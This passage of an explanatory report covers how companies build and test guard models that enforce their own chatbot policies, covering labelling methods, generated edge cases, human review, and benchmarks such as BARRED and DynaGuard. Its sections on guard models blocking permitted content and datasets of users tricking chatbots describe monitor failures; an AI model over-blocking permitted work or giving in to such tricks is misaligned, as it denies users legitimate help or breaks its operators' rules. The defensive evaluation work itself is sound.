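- *An ambiguous policy.* The bond question is an example, and the remedy is to rewrite the policy.
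- *Different values.* Jonas might believe that customers are better off with frank advice. No rewording will change his mind, so the bank has to decide whose view it adopts.

Oesterling and colleagues looked for these causes in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. For each person, they trained a small, readable model to predict that person's labels, then compared its rules with those of a model trained on safety experts' labels. Some raters labeled conversations unsafe because the user said something harmful, even though the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Others did so when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts labeled those replies safe, but the instructions didn't clearly cover them.

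The usual remedy for disagreement is a majority vote, which treats all three causes alike. A vote on the bond question would produce a label without clarifying the policy. But sorting disagreements by cause is partly a matter of interpretation, and Oesterling and colleagues admit that ambiguity and values are often hard to separate. For example, when Marta and Jonas wrote their exception, they were also deciding how much help the bank should give its customers.

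### Binocular Labeling

Having two people label everything is slow. Chakrabarti and colleagues needed clear policies and large labelled datasets to train their policy-reading guard model, CoPE, and they developed a method that sends people only the examples most likely to expose unclear wording. They call it *Binocular Labeling*. It works as follows:

1. The team writes a policy by hand.
2. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, rewrites the policy in different words while keeping the meaning, and the team tidies up the result.
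3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labels the same collection of posts twice, once under each version.
4. The team sets aside every post with two matching labels. It reads the others and chooses the label that is more faithful to the original policy.
5. Using these cases and SafetyKit's explanations, the team revises the policy, then repeats the process from step 2.
6. Once the two sets of labels agree with an F1 above 0.9, the team adopts the policy. Reviewers correct the remaining discrepancies by hand, and the result becomes training data.

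Two versions of a policy that mean the same thing should lead to the same labels. If they don't, some phrase can probably be read in more than one way. For example, the bank's policy might forbid "personal investment advice" and the paraphrase "individual guidance about investing". If the bond reply passes under the first and fails under the second, this is probably because "guidance" covers more than "advice", so the bank knows which word it has to define.

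F1 here measures agreement between two sets of labels, neither of which is known to be correct. Suppose the bank runs 1,000 exchanges through the process. Each version flags 100, including 85 that both flag. F1 is 2 × 85 / (100 + 100), or 0.85, so the bank needs another round. Its reviewers read just the 30 exchanges that only one version flagged. At an F1 of 0.9, one flag in ten would still depend on which wording the bank used.

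Some mismatches will have other causes. The paraphrase may have changed the meaning slightly, or GPT-4 may have answered differently the second time at random. Labelling the posts twice under an identical policy would show how much of the disagreement is random.

Chakrabarti and colleagues say the process was still "quite time consuming", but it spared people from labelling the vast majority of the posts. They define a sufficiently clear policy as one that people apply with an agreement of at least 0.9 F1. The loop instead measures how consistently GPT-4 labels posts under two wordings of the policy, and people might still disagree about posts that GPT-4 labels consistently.

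### Errors that both versions share

The method's main weakness is that step 4 doesn't catch mistakes that SafetyKit makes under both versions of the policy. The labels match in those cases, so nobody reads the post.

Suppose the bank's assistant says, "My favourite customers all put their bonus into our technology fund, and they've never looked back." This anecdote implies a recommendation, but GPT-4 might classify it as permitted under both wordings because it contains no explicit advice. The exchange would then enter the training set with that label, and the guard model would learn to allow similar ones.

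The two labels are likely to share errors because the same model produces both, so any weakness in how it interprets sales talk affects both. The paraphrase also has the same gaps as the original policy. If the bank forgot to allow the assistant to repeat advice from a customer's signed advisory report, the paraphrase will omit that exception too. Binocular Labeling is therefore poorly suited to finding missing rules, though it can find unclear wording.

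In the bank's invented run, if 2% of the 970 matching labels were wrong, the training set would contain about 19 errors that no reviewer had seen. A higher F1 wouldn't reveal them, and even more errors could go unreviewed because people would have fewer mismatches to read.

An obvious remedy is to read a random sample of the matches. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a deployed system that does something similar. It accepts a model's label automatically only when the model's score is very high or very low, and sends everything in between to people. Reviewers also check a sample of the accepted labels, at the same rate as they check labels made by people. Corrections from users' appeals go back into the training data. Appeals are useful because they come from outside the labelling process, but users don't appeal violations that the system missed.

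Using a different model for the second labelling might expose more errors. When Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label the same safety data, every pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of the examples. Two models can still share a misconception, so this wouldn't catch every error.

### People tend to accept the label they are shown

Reviewers also make mistakes, especially when software has already proposed an answer, because people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions (*automation bias*). This matters most in DynamoGuard's second round, where the reviewer faces 1,000 labelled examples and can approve any of them by doing nothing.

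Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the effect in an experiment with 410 paid annotators. In the main task, annotators tagged 200 excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccination, choosing themes from a list of 20. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted if at least three chose it. Without help, the annotators' tags overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When other annotators saw GPT-4's tags as suggestions, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared on the screen.

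The suggestions also made the annotators look more reliable. Full agreement among the five rose from 8% to 38% when the screen highlighted GPT-4's choices in advance. GPT-4 also seemed to perform better, with an F1 of 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Annotators felt more confident with the suggestions but didn't work faster.

If a company shows both reviewers the same proposed labels before measuring kappa, the result may therefore reflect their shared trust in the software. Testing the guard model on those labels will then probably give error rates that are too low. The experiment used crowdworkers on a subjective task, and a compliance officer who knows the rule may be harder to sway. Schroeder and colleagues leave that question to later work.

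Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted several kinds of error. Participants caught 82% of the typos, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the written rules, although a summary of the rules was on every screen.

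That last figure is worrying for policy review, where nearly every hard case depends on the written rules. But it doesn't prove automation bias. Every participant saw AI suggestions, so the study can't distinguish mistakes caused by trusting the AI too much from mistakes caused by difficulty with the rules. Participants who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect.

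Participants also flagged fewer errors when they had to type in the correct value afterwards. A review tool that requires a written reason only when a reviewer changes a label could discourage corrections in the same way. Dynamo AI's check avoids this in the first round, at least in principle, because the reviewer should be able to name a matching behaviour whichever label she chooses.

The simplest protection is to hide the proposed label until the reviewer has decided, though this may take longer. In a small test in *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators judged the emotions in short texts, first with a language model's labels visible and then without them. Without the labels, they took about 50% longer and agreement fell only slightly. Schroeder and colleagues found a much stronger effect in a larger experiment, and a test with two people and 40 texts in the first phase is weak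 evidence against it. A bank could compromise by hiding the labels for a random 100 of its 1,000 examples and checking how often its reviewers disagree with the software.

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of how much compliance reviewers improve a guard model. A fairly simple test would be to train one guard model on the generated data as it stands and another on the same data after review, then compare their errors on examples labelled by people who had no part in either. Dynamo AI presents its review step as critical but reports no such comparison, and Chakrabarti and colleagues don't test CoPE without its manual corrections. *BARRED* checks its labels with debating models, so its results don't measure the effect of human review. For now, the case for human review rests on the plausible argument that someone has to understand the policy to label examples correctly.

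### Advice on writing the policy

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with ROOST, which makes open-source safety tools, gives the most specific advice on wording a policy. It recommends four parts: instructions on how to answer, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and four to six short borderline examples that include both violations and permitted content. Chakrabarti and colleagues use nearly the same format, with a definition, a list of what the policy covers, a list of exceptions and some borderline examples.

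The bank's policy might look like this after Marta and Jonas have finished with it:

- **Definition.** *Personal investment advice* means telling a customer what to buy, sell or hold.
- **Violates.** Recommending an investment to the customer, directly or through a story about other people. Suggesting how she should divide her savings.
- **Permitted.** Defining financial terms. Quoting fees. Describing how a type of investment behaves or what people in general do, if the reply names no product and doesn't tell the customer what to do.
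- **Examples.** "Bond prices usually swing less than share prices" is permitted. "Most customers your age choose our bond fund" is a violation.

The guide also warns against words such as "generally" and "usually" in the rules, which can cause false positives or confusion. A rule that the assistant "should generally avoid discussing funds" doesn't specify when discussion is acceptable. If two rules can conflict, the policy should state which takes priority. Doing so would have settled the dispute between Marta and Jonas. OpenAI recommends sending truly ambiguous cases to a person.

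The guide suggests keeping a policy to 400 to 600 tokens, or about 300 to 450 English words. The model can give reasonable results with policies of around 10,000 tokens, but a long policy may confuse it, and a short one may lack necessary detail. Putting several policies into one prompt causes "small but meaningful" losses of accuracy. OpenAI bases the recommended range on early testing but gives no figures to support it, and tells developers to experiment.

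These limits apply only to policy-reading guard models. The review process makes them harder to stay within, because every resolved dispute tends to add a sentence to the policy. After 50 arguments like the one about bonds, the bank's policy could be several pages long. The bank would then have to merge exceptions that share a principle, or move some of them into a separate policy. A policy-specific guard model doesn't have this problem when it runs, because its training examples cover the exceptions.

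### Whether a policy should leave room for judgement

Chakrabarti and colleagues want policies to be as unambiguous as language allows. They argue that large platforms make too many decisions to think carefully about more than a tiny fraction of them. Frontline reviewers are mostly not allowed to use discretion, and classifiers are unable to use it. Having to write clear rules also forces a company to spell out its criteria instead of assuming that everybody shares them. For CoPE, the team avoided rules that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended, because the text alone isn't enough to determine either.

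That restriction excludes much of what real policies cover. The bank's exception for signed advisory reports, for example, depends on a document outside the conversation. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation depends on context, time and intention, so a written policy given to a model can't replace human decisions. *Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026), which examines moderation on Reddit, calls ambiguity "a deliberate design feature". Broad principles let moderators handle unforeseen situations, while very specific rules create loopholes. If a rule allows more than one reasonable decision, a model that disagrees with a moderator hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The paper proposes measuring whether each decision is defensible under the rules, and automating only where defensibility is high.

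Removing ambiguity can also change what a rule requires. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rewrite five of the most disputed rules in a set adapted from Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models. The study simulated 12 interpreters by telling a second model to read each rule in different ways borrowed from legal practice, such as narrowly or broadly. Disagreement was 0 if all the interpreters reached the same verdict and 1 if they split evenly. After the rewrites, average disagreement across 5,000 real conversations fell from between 0.27 and 0.41 to below 0.1 for every rule.

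One original rule required a model to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the rewritten version requires only that it not "promote or condone" torture. A neutral history of torture arguably breaks the original rule but clearly satisfies the rewrite. Most of the seven people who compared the selected rewrites with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule does what its author intended. For example, the bank could get near-perfect agreement with the rule "never mention investments", but customers could then no longer ask about fees.

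A company also can't reliably find ambiguity by reading its policy for vague words, because a rule that sounds decisive, such as "Give no personal investment advice," can still divide reviewers. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) measures ambiguity by how much people disagree about concrete cases. Each rater answers whether the policy permits a case and whether it prohibits it, and the two answers are combined into a verdict of 1 for permitted, 0 for prohibited or 0.5 for unclear. If the average verdict on a case is *x*, the disagreement is 4*x*(1 − *x*), and the policy's score is the average disagreement over all the cases. With ten compliance officers, a five-to-five split on the bond question scores 1, a nine-to-one split scores 0.36, and a unanimous verdict either way scores 0.

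Dong and colleagues tested the measure on 20 university speech policies and 20 real campus controversies, with 30 people judging each policy. Scores from simulated raters had a moderate rank correlation of 0.48 with the human scores. Asking a language model directly how ambiguous each policy was worked much worse. Another set of policies included some that were written to sound clear but divide people in practice. The direct ratings ranked that set in nearly the reverse order. Marta and Jonas were therefore right to argue over an actual reply, since the five-word rule had looked clear enough on its own.

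The arguments for ambiguity are strongest when a person applies the rule. A moderator who meets a vague phrase can ask colleagues, look at the context and explain the decision later, whereas a guard model applies whatever reading it learned in training. The bank should therefore write down every distinction that it can state and wants to enforce, and send the remaining cases to people. But a customer in a chat won't wait for a compliance officer, so in practice the bank has to choose a default for those cases. It can let doubtful replies through and have Marta read them the next morning, which means that some bad advice will reach customers first, or it can block them and accept more false positives.

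## Controlled experiments on training with generated edge cases

Vendors and researchers argue that a guard model learns a policy better when its training examples include difficult ones. To test this in a controlled experiment, researchers train the same model twice, changing only the data, and count each version's errors on examples that people have labelled. Several research groups have published similar experiments.

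### How BARRED writes an edge case and checks its label

*BARRED* describes a method that Mazza and Levi developed at the company Plurai for training policy-specific guard models. The method needs only a written rule and a few unlabelled examples (10 to 30 in their experiments). A language model, GPT-5-mini, carries out the remaining work in four steps.

1. The model lists the *dimensions* along which cases under the rule can vary, and then a range of values for each. At the bank, one dimension might be how much the customer reveals about herself, with values running from nothing at all to her age, salary and savings.
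2. The software picks a dimension, a value and a label at random, so violations and permitted examples come up equally often.
3. The model writes an example that fits the value and the label, makes it as hard to classify as it can, and explains why the label is correct.
4. Three more copies of the model debate the label. An *advocate* defends it and never gives way. Two *judges* decide for themselves, one under instructions to catch every possible violation and the other to flag only clear ones. If they don't both accept the label, they read the other arguments and decide again.

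When both judges accept the label, the example enters the training set. Otherwise the model rewrites the example to meet their objections, and a new debate starts. After a set number of failed attempts, the software discards the example.

One rule in the experiments requires a customer-service chatbot to redirect any user who repeats or rephrases the same message three times. The software prompted GPT-5-mini for a permitted example in which the user swaps a word for its opposite, so that two questions look alike but mean different things. The model generated a conversation about combined bets, which pay out only if every part, or "leg", wins. The user asks whether adding legs raises the payout, then whether adding legs lowers it, and then whether removing legs lowers it.

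The two judges disagreed, and they still disagreed after the second round because each had switched to the other's view. The objection was that the user was asking about one idea in three ways. GPT-5-mini then removed the second question and added one at the end about whether a bettor can cash out early, and few people would call that conversation repetitive.

The repaired example's label is less open to dispute, but the example is also much easier. When Marta and Jonas disagreed about bonds, they rewrote the bank's policy. BARRED rewrites the example instead, so nobody decides whether opposite questions count as repeats, and the guard model may never see a case like that. The rule takes effect at three repeats, but the paper describes the permitted label as covering three or fewer. By that description, the first version was correctly labelled even if all three questions were the same. A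 person reviewing the example might have noticed this conflict.

The debate works better on obvious mistakes. Another rule forbids a chatbot to reveal the GPS coordinates of individual employees. Asked for a permitted example, GPT-5-mini wrote one in which the chatbot lists three named technicians and their exact positions. Both judges rejected the "permitted" label in both rounds. In the rewritten version, the chatbot declines to locate any technician and gives the coordinates of two service centres. This version is a useful near miss because it contains coordinates but breaks no rule.

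### Accuracy on four tasks

Mazza and Levi generated 1,000 examples for each of four tasks and fine-tuned several small models on them. Two tasks use the rules above. In the third, the guard model checks whether a plan from an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks with other software) follows its instructions. In the fourth, the guard model recognises health advice. Each task has a test set of 112 to 200 examples that people labelled or edited, and the table gives each model's accuracy, the share it classified correctly. Qwen 14B is a freely available model with 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

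| Model | Repeated messages | Employee locations | Agent's plans | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, untrained | 48% | 53% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen 14B, trained with BARRED | 93% | 85% | 92% | 85% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, trained with BARRED | 96% | 87% | 93% | 89% |
| GPT-5-mini, untrained | 94% | 87% | 92% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, untrained | 89% | 77% | 87% | 75% |

With only the rule in its prompt, Qwen 14B did little better than guessing on three of the four tasks. After training on 1,000 generated examples, it scored at least 85% on all four.

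Mazza and Levi also conclude that the trained Qwen model surpasses frontier models, but their results don't support this. GPT-5-mini, which wrote and judged the training data, beats the trained Qwen model on two of the four tasks and ties on a third. Each of those two leads is only about two test examples, so it would be fairer to call all three tasks a draw. The trained Qwen model clearly wins only on health advice, where the larger GPT-4.1 also reached 85% without any training. The claim is better supported for the trained GPT-4.1-nano, which ties or beats GPT-5-mini on all four tasks, though its only large lead is also on health advice.

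BARRED mostly transfers a large model's judgement about one rule to a small model. This is still useful because a guard model has to run on every message, and a small one is cheaper and faster.

The method also generates test examples, which a person then verifies. On some tasks, the guard models score higher on these examples than on other test data. The trained Qwen model scored 98% on the generated health test but 85% on the other health test. A company that tested only on generated data would have expected about one error in 50 but got about one in seven.

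Accuracy also doesn't distinguish false positives from missed violations, and Mazza and Levi report neither. An accuracy of 85% on the 200 health examples means 30 errors. If half the examples contain advice, the guard model could have wrongly flagged 30 of the 100 permitted examples and caught every violation, or missed 30 violations and flagged nothing wrongly.

*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (Wang, 2026) shows that two models with similar accuracy can make very different errors. The system isn't a guard model, but it makes a similar yes-or-no decision about whether a home-care agency should offer a particular shift to a particular carer. Wang trained a small Qwen model on 11,600 recorded decisions by GPT-5.4-nano, then compared both models with the judgement of a professional scheduler. The Qwen model was slightly more accurate (88.8% against 86.6%) and had a lower rate of wrong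 rejections (2.4% against 9.8%), but it had a higher rate of wrong approvals (27.3% against 19.9%). In a guard model, the same difference would mean far fewer false positives and many more missed violations. Wang had deleted recorded rejections that didn't cite a firm conflict, which may have made the Qwen model more lenient.

### Training without the debate

To test whether the debate matters, Mazza and Levi trained one guard model on the examples as first written and another on examples that a single model had criticised and revised.

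| How the examples were checked | Accuracy on human-labelled test | Accuracy on generated test |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 85% | 99% |
| No checking | 58% | 65% |
| Self-refinement by a single model | 53% | 65% |

The paper doesn't identify the task, but a 27-point drop is large on any of them. A likely reason is that some examples written to fall just on one side of the policy boundary end up on the other, so the wrong labels cluster near the boundary, where correct labels matter most for training the guard model. Sharma and colleagues had a similar problem with the red-teaming data they left out of their chemical-weapons classifier.

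Mazza and Levi suggest that self-refinement failed because a model without an opponent tends to confirm its first judgement. That could explain why self-refinement didn't help, but the five-point gap between it and no checking, which would be ten examples on a test of 200, is too small to show that it did harm.

The experiment is good evidence for checking the labels of generated edge cases, but it doesn't show that edge cases are better than ordinary examples, because no version of the guard model was trained on 1,000 clear cases.

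Mazza and Levi tested variety by generating training data from different numbers of dimension values, and repeated each experiment five times. Accuracy rose quickly over the first values and then more slowly. A bank would probably gain more from a moderate range of situations than from hundreds of versions of the bond question.

### Fewer missed violations, more false positives

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment at AWS that counts both kinds of error. The guard model checks an agent's proposed action, such as a bank transfer, against a policy and allows or blocks it. A typical rule limits each transfer to $500. Every violation in the test uses an allowed tool in a way the policy forbids, so the guard model can't succeed by blocking certain tools.

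Training ran for ten rounds. In each round, a language model wrote new requests, an agent proposed actions in response, and the software carried them out in a sandbox, a closed copy of the real system. A second language model labelled the results. The guard model then trained on equal numbers of violations and permitted actions, including cases it had just got wrong. The main test had 535 violations and 535 permitted actions.

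| | Violations missed | Permitted cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 105 (19.6%) | 19 (3.6%) |
| After ten rounds | 44 (8.2%) | 40 (7.5%) |

Training prevented 61 missed violations and added 21 false positives, which seems worthwhile when violations and harmless messages are equally common. At a bank where almost every message is harmless, doubling the false positive rate could annoy far more customers than catching the extra violations would protect.

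Making an untrained guard model stricter can also reduce missed violations, and Shang and colleagues checked whether this would work as well as training. Their guard model can call for an action to be verified or modified instead of blocking it. When they counted these milder responses as blocks, the trained model still made fewer errors of both kinds. But training raised the share of violating actions flagged in some way only from 96.7% to 96.8%, while wrong flags fell from 6.6% to 5.3%. Much of the improvement in the table therefore seems to come from firmer responses to violations that the untrained model already flagged.

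The source of the labels may also affect the error rates. In a second run, the labels came from a program that checks each rule exactly instead of from the language model. The resulting guard model missed more violations (11.4%) and blocked fewer permitted cases (6.5%). But each run generated its own examples, and Shang and colleagues trained only once with each source, so the differences could have other causes.

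The mix of labels is another possible cause of false positives. BARRED and Shang et al. both train on equal numbers of violations and permitted examples, although real traffic is mostly permitted. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guard models for local language settings, compared balanced data with a natural mix, which has far more safe examples than unsafe ones. The guard model trained on the natural mix had a false positive rate of 0.2%. With balanced data, the rate was 0.9% or 1.7%, depending on whether the researchers had also augmented the data. Other measures changed little. A company that trains on generated data could try a more natural mix with little effort by adding more permitted examples.

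### How DynaGuard learns to read policies

BARRED trains a new model for every rule, whereas Hoover and colleagues used generated examples to train a single model, DynaGuard, to apply whatever policy it receives. They built the DynaBench dataset for this purpose and published the work in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

DynaGuard's developers first wrote about 500 rules by hand, on subjects from tone of voice to refunds and medical privacy. With help from several language models, they expanded these to 5,000, then read them and removed ambiguous ones. Software combined the rules into policies, usually with three or four rules but sometimes with dozens, and a language model paraphrased them. This produced 40,000 different policies, so DynaGuard could not do well by memorising a few.

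For each policy, a language model wrote a conversation between a user and a chatbot. In some conversations, the user tries to trick the chatbot into breaking a rule, and the chatbot either gives in or resists. The model was sometimes instructed to write a violation that comes close to complying, but not to write a permitted conversation that comes close to a violation. Conversations in which the chatbot resists a trick can still serve as examples of the second kind.

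GPT-4o labelled the conversations by checking one rule at a time, because language models judge single rules more reliably than whole policies. A conversation counted as a violation if it failed any check. DynaGuard has to consider all the rules together, which is harder.

Even a low error rate in these checks can produce many wrong labels. If GPT-4o wrongly finds a violation in 1% of checks, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong finding under a policy with ten rules is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With 50 rules, it is about 40%. Training on these wrong labels would make DynaGuard flag permitted conversations, especially under long policies.

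By contrast, the labelling instructions tell GPT-4o to choose "not violated" when a case is completely ambiguous. In one of the paper's examples, a rule applies only to enterprise customers and nothing in the conversation indicates what kind of customer is asking, so the label is "not violated". Hoover and colleagues chose to let doubtful cases through by default, and the bank also had to choose a default for its doubtful replies.

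While building the dataset, Hoover and colleagues reviewed 40 examples at a time and revised the process until people agreed with at least 90% of the labels. Afterwards, three annotators divided up 743 training examples, chosen to be harder than average, and agreed with 92.6% of the labels (Cohen's kappa was 0.85). Only one person read each example, so this kappa measures how well people agreed with GPT-4o's labels, not with each other. Several people did read the same sample of 25 test examples, and they agreed with each other on all of them and with 24 of the 25 labels.

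DynaGuard's training has two stages. The first uses 80,000 labelled examples, half from DynaBench and half from four older datasets of harmful content. About a third of these examples include written reasoning before the label. The second stage uses reinforcement learning on 11,000 examples. The model writes several answers to each example, and training makes the answers that score above the average for that example more likely.

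### What the DynaBench data adds

Hoover and colleagues trained the same four-billion-parameter Qwen model on different mixtures of data to measure the effect of each kind. They tested each version on WildGuard, which covers conventional harms, and on 543 handcrafted DynaBench examples whose rules don't appear in the training set.

| Training data | F1 on WildGuard | F1 on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
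| None | 41% | 27% |
| Conventional safety data only | 80% | 33% |
| DynaBench only | 68% | 75% |
| Half of each, same total | 77% | 67% |
| Half of each, twice as many examples in the first stage | 75% | 72% |

Training on conventional safety data barely helped the model enforce companies' own rules, which supports the earlier point that a general list of harms isn't enough. Training on DynaBench may have helped partly by teaching the model to answer in the right format, but the safety data presumably taught this too and raised the DynaBench score by only about seven points. Training on DynaBench also improved the detection of conventional harms, although DynaBench contains no list of them.

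Training on both sources gave a model with more even scores, but on each test it did worse than the model trained only on the matching source. A bank that cares only about its own rules might do better with a model trained on DynaBench alone. Training on written reasoning made no real difference to the DynaBench score, but it raised the WildGuard score from 53% to 68% for the model trained only on DynaBench data.

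The larger DynaGuard model, with eight billion parameters, still fails on certain kinds of rule. It was wrong on 73% of test examples that required factual knowledge, 61% of those with multi-clause rules and 53% of those that involved counting, but only 1.4% of those with industry-specific rules. The 543 examples were spread over 16 kinds of difficulty, so some of these percentages must rest on few examples. But a bank whose policy involves counting, such as "offer a human adviser after the third complaint", should still test that rule separately.

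### DynaGuard on another team's test

The eight-billion-parameter version of DynaGuard wrongly flagged 9% of the permitted conversations in DynaBench, calculated from the precision and recall that *AdaGuard* reports. DynaGuard caught 184 of the 267 violations, a recall of 69%. Its precision was 88%, so it flagged 209 conversations in all, including 25 of the 276 permitted ones.

The same calculation works for the 1,000 test examples in AdaptiveSafety, a dataset that the AdaGuard team built, mostly from records of agents' actions.

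| | DynaBench: false positive rate | DynaBench: recall | AdaptiveSafety: false positive rate | AdaptiveSafety: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B | 9% | 69% | 45% | 73% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 21% | 75% | 3% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 75% | 42% | 94% |

Each guard model rarely blocks permitted content on its own team's test but does so far more often on the other team's. A company that picked DynaGuard for its 9% false positive rate could find that it blocks almost half of permitted cases in an unfamiliar setting. The comparison is a little unfair to DynaGuard, which was trained on conversations, not agents' actions. GPT-5.2 also flags 42% of the permitted AdaptiveSafety examples, so the AdaGuard team may separate permitted from prohibited content differently than other models do.

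AdaGuard's training set includes examples in which the record stays the same and the policy changes, much like Liu and colleagues' training data. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses the same idea for images, with 1,908 pairs in which one policy blocks an image and another allows it. *LPG* (2026) similarly changes DynaBench's test examples by deleting the rules that a conversation breaks. The next section covers how DynaGuard performs on these changed examples.

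### Training for one policy or reading it at run time

The main alternative to training a guard model for one policy, as BARRED does, is to use a model that reads the policy, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the 120-billion-parameter version scored 46.3% on an internal test and the 20-billion-parameter version 43.6%. The general-purpose models they were built from scored about 32%, and OpenAI's internal tool, Safety Reasoner, scored 52.2%.

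These scores understate how accurately the model judges individual policies, because each test message comes with several policies and the model gets credit only if it is right about all of them. If there were five policies and the model judged each correctly 86% of the time, independently of the others, it would score 0.86⁵, or about 47%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so outsiders can't work out the accuracy per policy. The score also combines false positives with missed violations. On two easier public tests, gpt-oss-safeguard had F1 scores of about 79% to 83%, only two to four points above the models it was built from.

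OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than a model that reads the policy, but it gives no figures. It recommends using a model that reads the policy when a harm is new or changing, when the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, when a developer has too few examples, or when well-explained labels matter more than speed. In some recent launches, OpenAI spent as much as 16% of its total computing power on safety reasoning. Few companies would devote that share to a guard model.

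*BARRED* suggests that far fewer examples can be enough for a single rule. The trained Qwen 14B beat the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model by 4 to 10 points on the human-labelled tests. However, Mazza and Levi chose the tests and gave every model the same prompt, which may not suit gpt-oss-safeguard as well as the four-part policy OpenAI recommends. GPT-5-mini, which was given the rule at run time, roughly matched the trained model on three tasks, so the advantage of training depends on which prompted model is used for comparison. Lakara and colleagues also found that their trained guard models beat a larger prompted one.

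*Multi-Tier Edge Triage* (2026) is a more recent comparison on medical safety policies. In one test, a small trained classifier made 11 errors and a prompted Gemini model made 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The classifier took 39 milliseconds per message and Gemini took 569. A customer waiting for an answer would notice a half-second delay on every message, especially if the guard model checks both the question and the reply.

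A guard model that reads the policy can also apply it badly. *Shieldstral* (2026) presents a three-billion-parameter guard model that accepts custom policies, and reports an F1 of 91.3% on the developers' own test of this ability. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave the model the social network Bluesky's policy, which is about 3,000 words long, and 1,000 randomly chosen posts. People judged 2.7% of the posts unsafe. Shieldstral flagged 34%, while a general-purpose model from the same family flagged about 10%. Moderating public posts with images is a different task from moderating chatbot messages, and the long policy may have been unlike anything in Shieldstral's training, but a company that relied on the 91.3% would have expected much better results.

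Examples can also go into the prompt, without any training. Majumdar and colleagues compared such examples with written rules on the same posts. The best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with past moderation decisions as examples. For Gemma 4, an open model, examples raised recall from 67% to 92% but lowered precision from 42% to 31%. The prompt contained ten examples for each kind of violation and only ten safe posts in total, which may have led the model to flag too many posts. By contrast, adding specific rules and exceptions to the bare category descriptions roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged.

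Another option is to turn labelled edge cases into written guidance. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) describes software that analyses 240 to 480 labelled examples and writes a short "decision playbook", which the model receives along with the official policy. Macro F1 rose by 4.2 to 11.1 points across three tasks. False positive rates for posts about particular demographic groups fell by up to 24 points. Marta and Jonas did much the same by hand when they added an exception for general facts about bonds. A playbook leaves the model unchanged, and staff can read it and correct any errors.

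Wang recommends using a prompted model while the rules are still changing, then training a small model on its recorded decisions once the rules settle. In the home-care system, an early prompt approved only 2 of 49 carers for a shift, and changing one line raised this to 40. Correcting a trained model would have taken days or weeks. The small model was about seven times cheaper to run and 2.5 times faster, though it hadn't yet gone into service. It also approved more carers the scheduler would have rejected than the prompted model did, so a bank following this plan would need to measure both kinds of error again before switching.

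## Tests of whether guard models follow the policy text

A bank that buys a policy-reading guard model expects to change the model's behaviour by editing a sentence in the policy. Ordinary test scores can't show whether this works, because a model can reach the right verdict without following the policy. For example, under a policy that forbids investment advice, a guard model may flag "put all your savings into our technology fund" because it applied the rule, or because it learned in training that replies like this are usually violations.

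To separate the two explanations, researchers keep the conversation the same and change only the policy. If the bank obtains a licence to give investment advice and deletes its rule against doing so, the recommendation becomes permitted. A guard model that still flags it is producing a false positive by applying a pattern learned in training instead of the current policy.

| Change to the policy | Correct response | Error if the model ignores the change |
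|---|---|---|
| Delete the rule that the conversation breaks | Stop flagging it | False positive |
| Add a rule that the conversation breaks | Start flagging it | Missed violation |
| Reorder or reword the rules without changing their meaning | Keep the same verdict | None |

The last change is a control because it keeps the policy's meaning the same. If the verdicts change anyway, they depend on something other than the rules.

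### Deleting the broken rule

In *LPG*, a team at Johns Hopkins University used conversations from DynaBench, the dataset of custom rules that DynaGuard was trained on. For each conversation that broke a rule, the team deleted only that rule from the policy, so the right answer changed from "unsafe" to "safe".

| Model | Verdicts that correctly became "safe" |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model | 64% |
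| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% |

DynaGuard-8B is the only one of the three with special training to apply custom policies, and it did worst.

The 64% for the ordinary Qwen model is an unreliable baseline. The model's accuracy and F1 imply that it caught only about one violation in five when the rule was present, so it had few flags to withdraw. The reasoning version is a better comparison because its F1 with the full policy was almost the same as DynaGuard-8B's (55% and 57%). It withdrew its flags far more reliably.

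DynaGuard's verdicts depend at least partly on the policy. Deleting every rule made all three models label nearly everything safe, and their F1 scores fell below 6%. The verdicts seem to depend on whether the policy contains rules, but not enough on which rules it contains. The training data may explain this. A language model wrote each DynaBench conversation for a particular policy, so a conversation that broke a rule normally came with that rule. Training therefore did little to teach DynaGuard what to do when the rule was missing.

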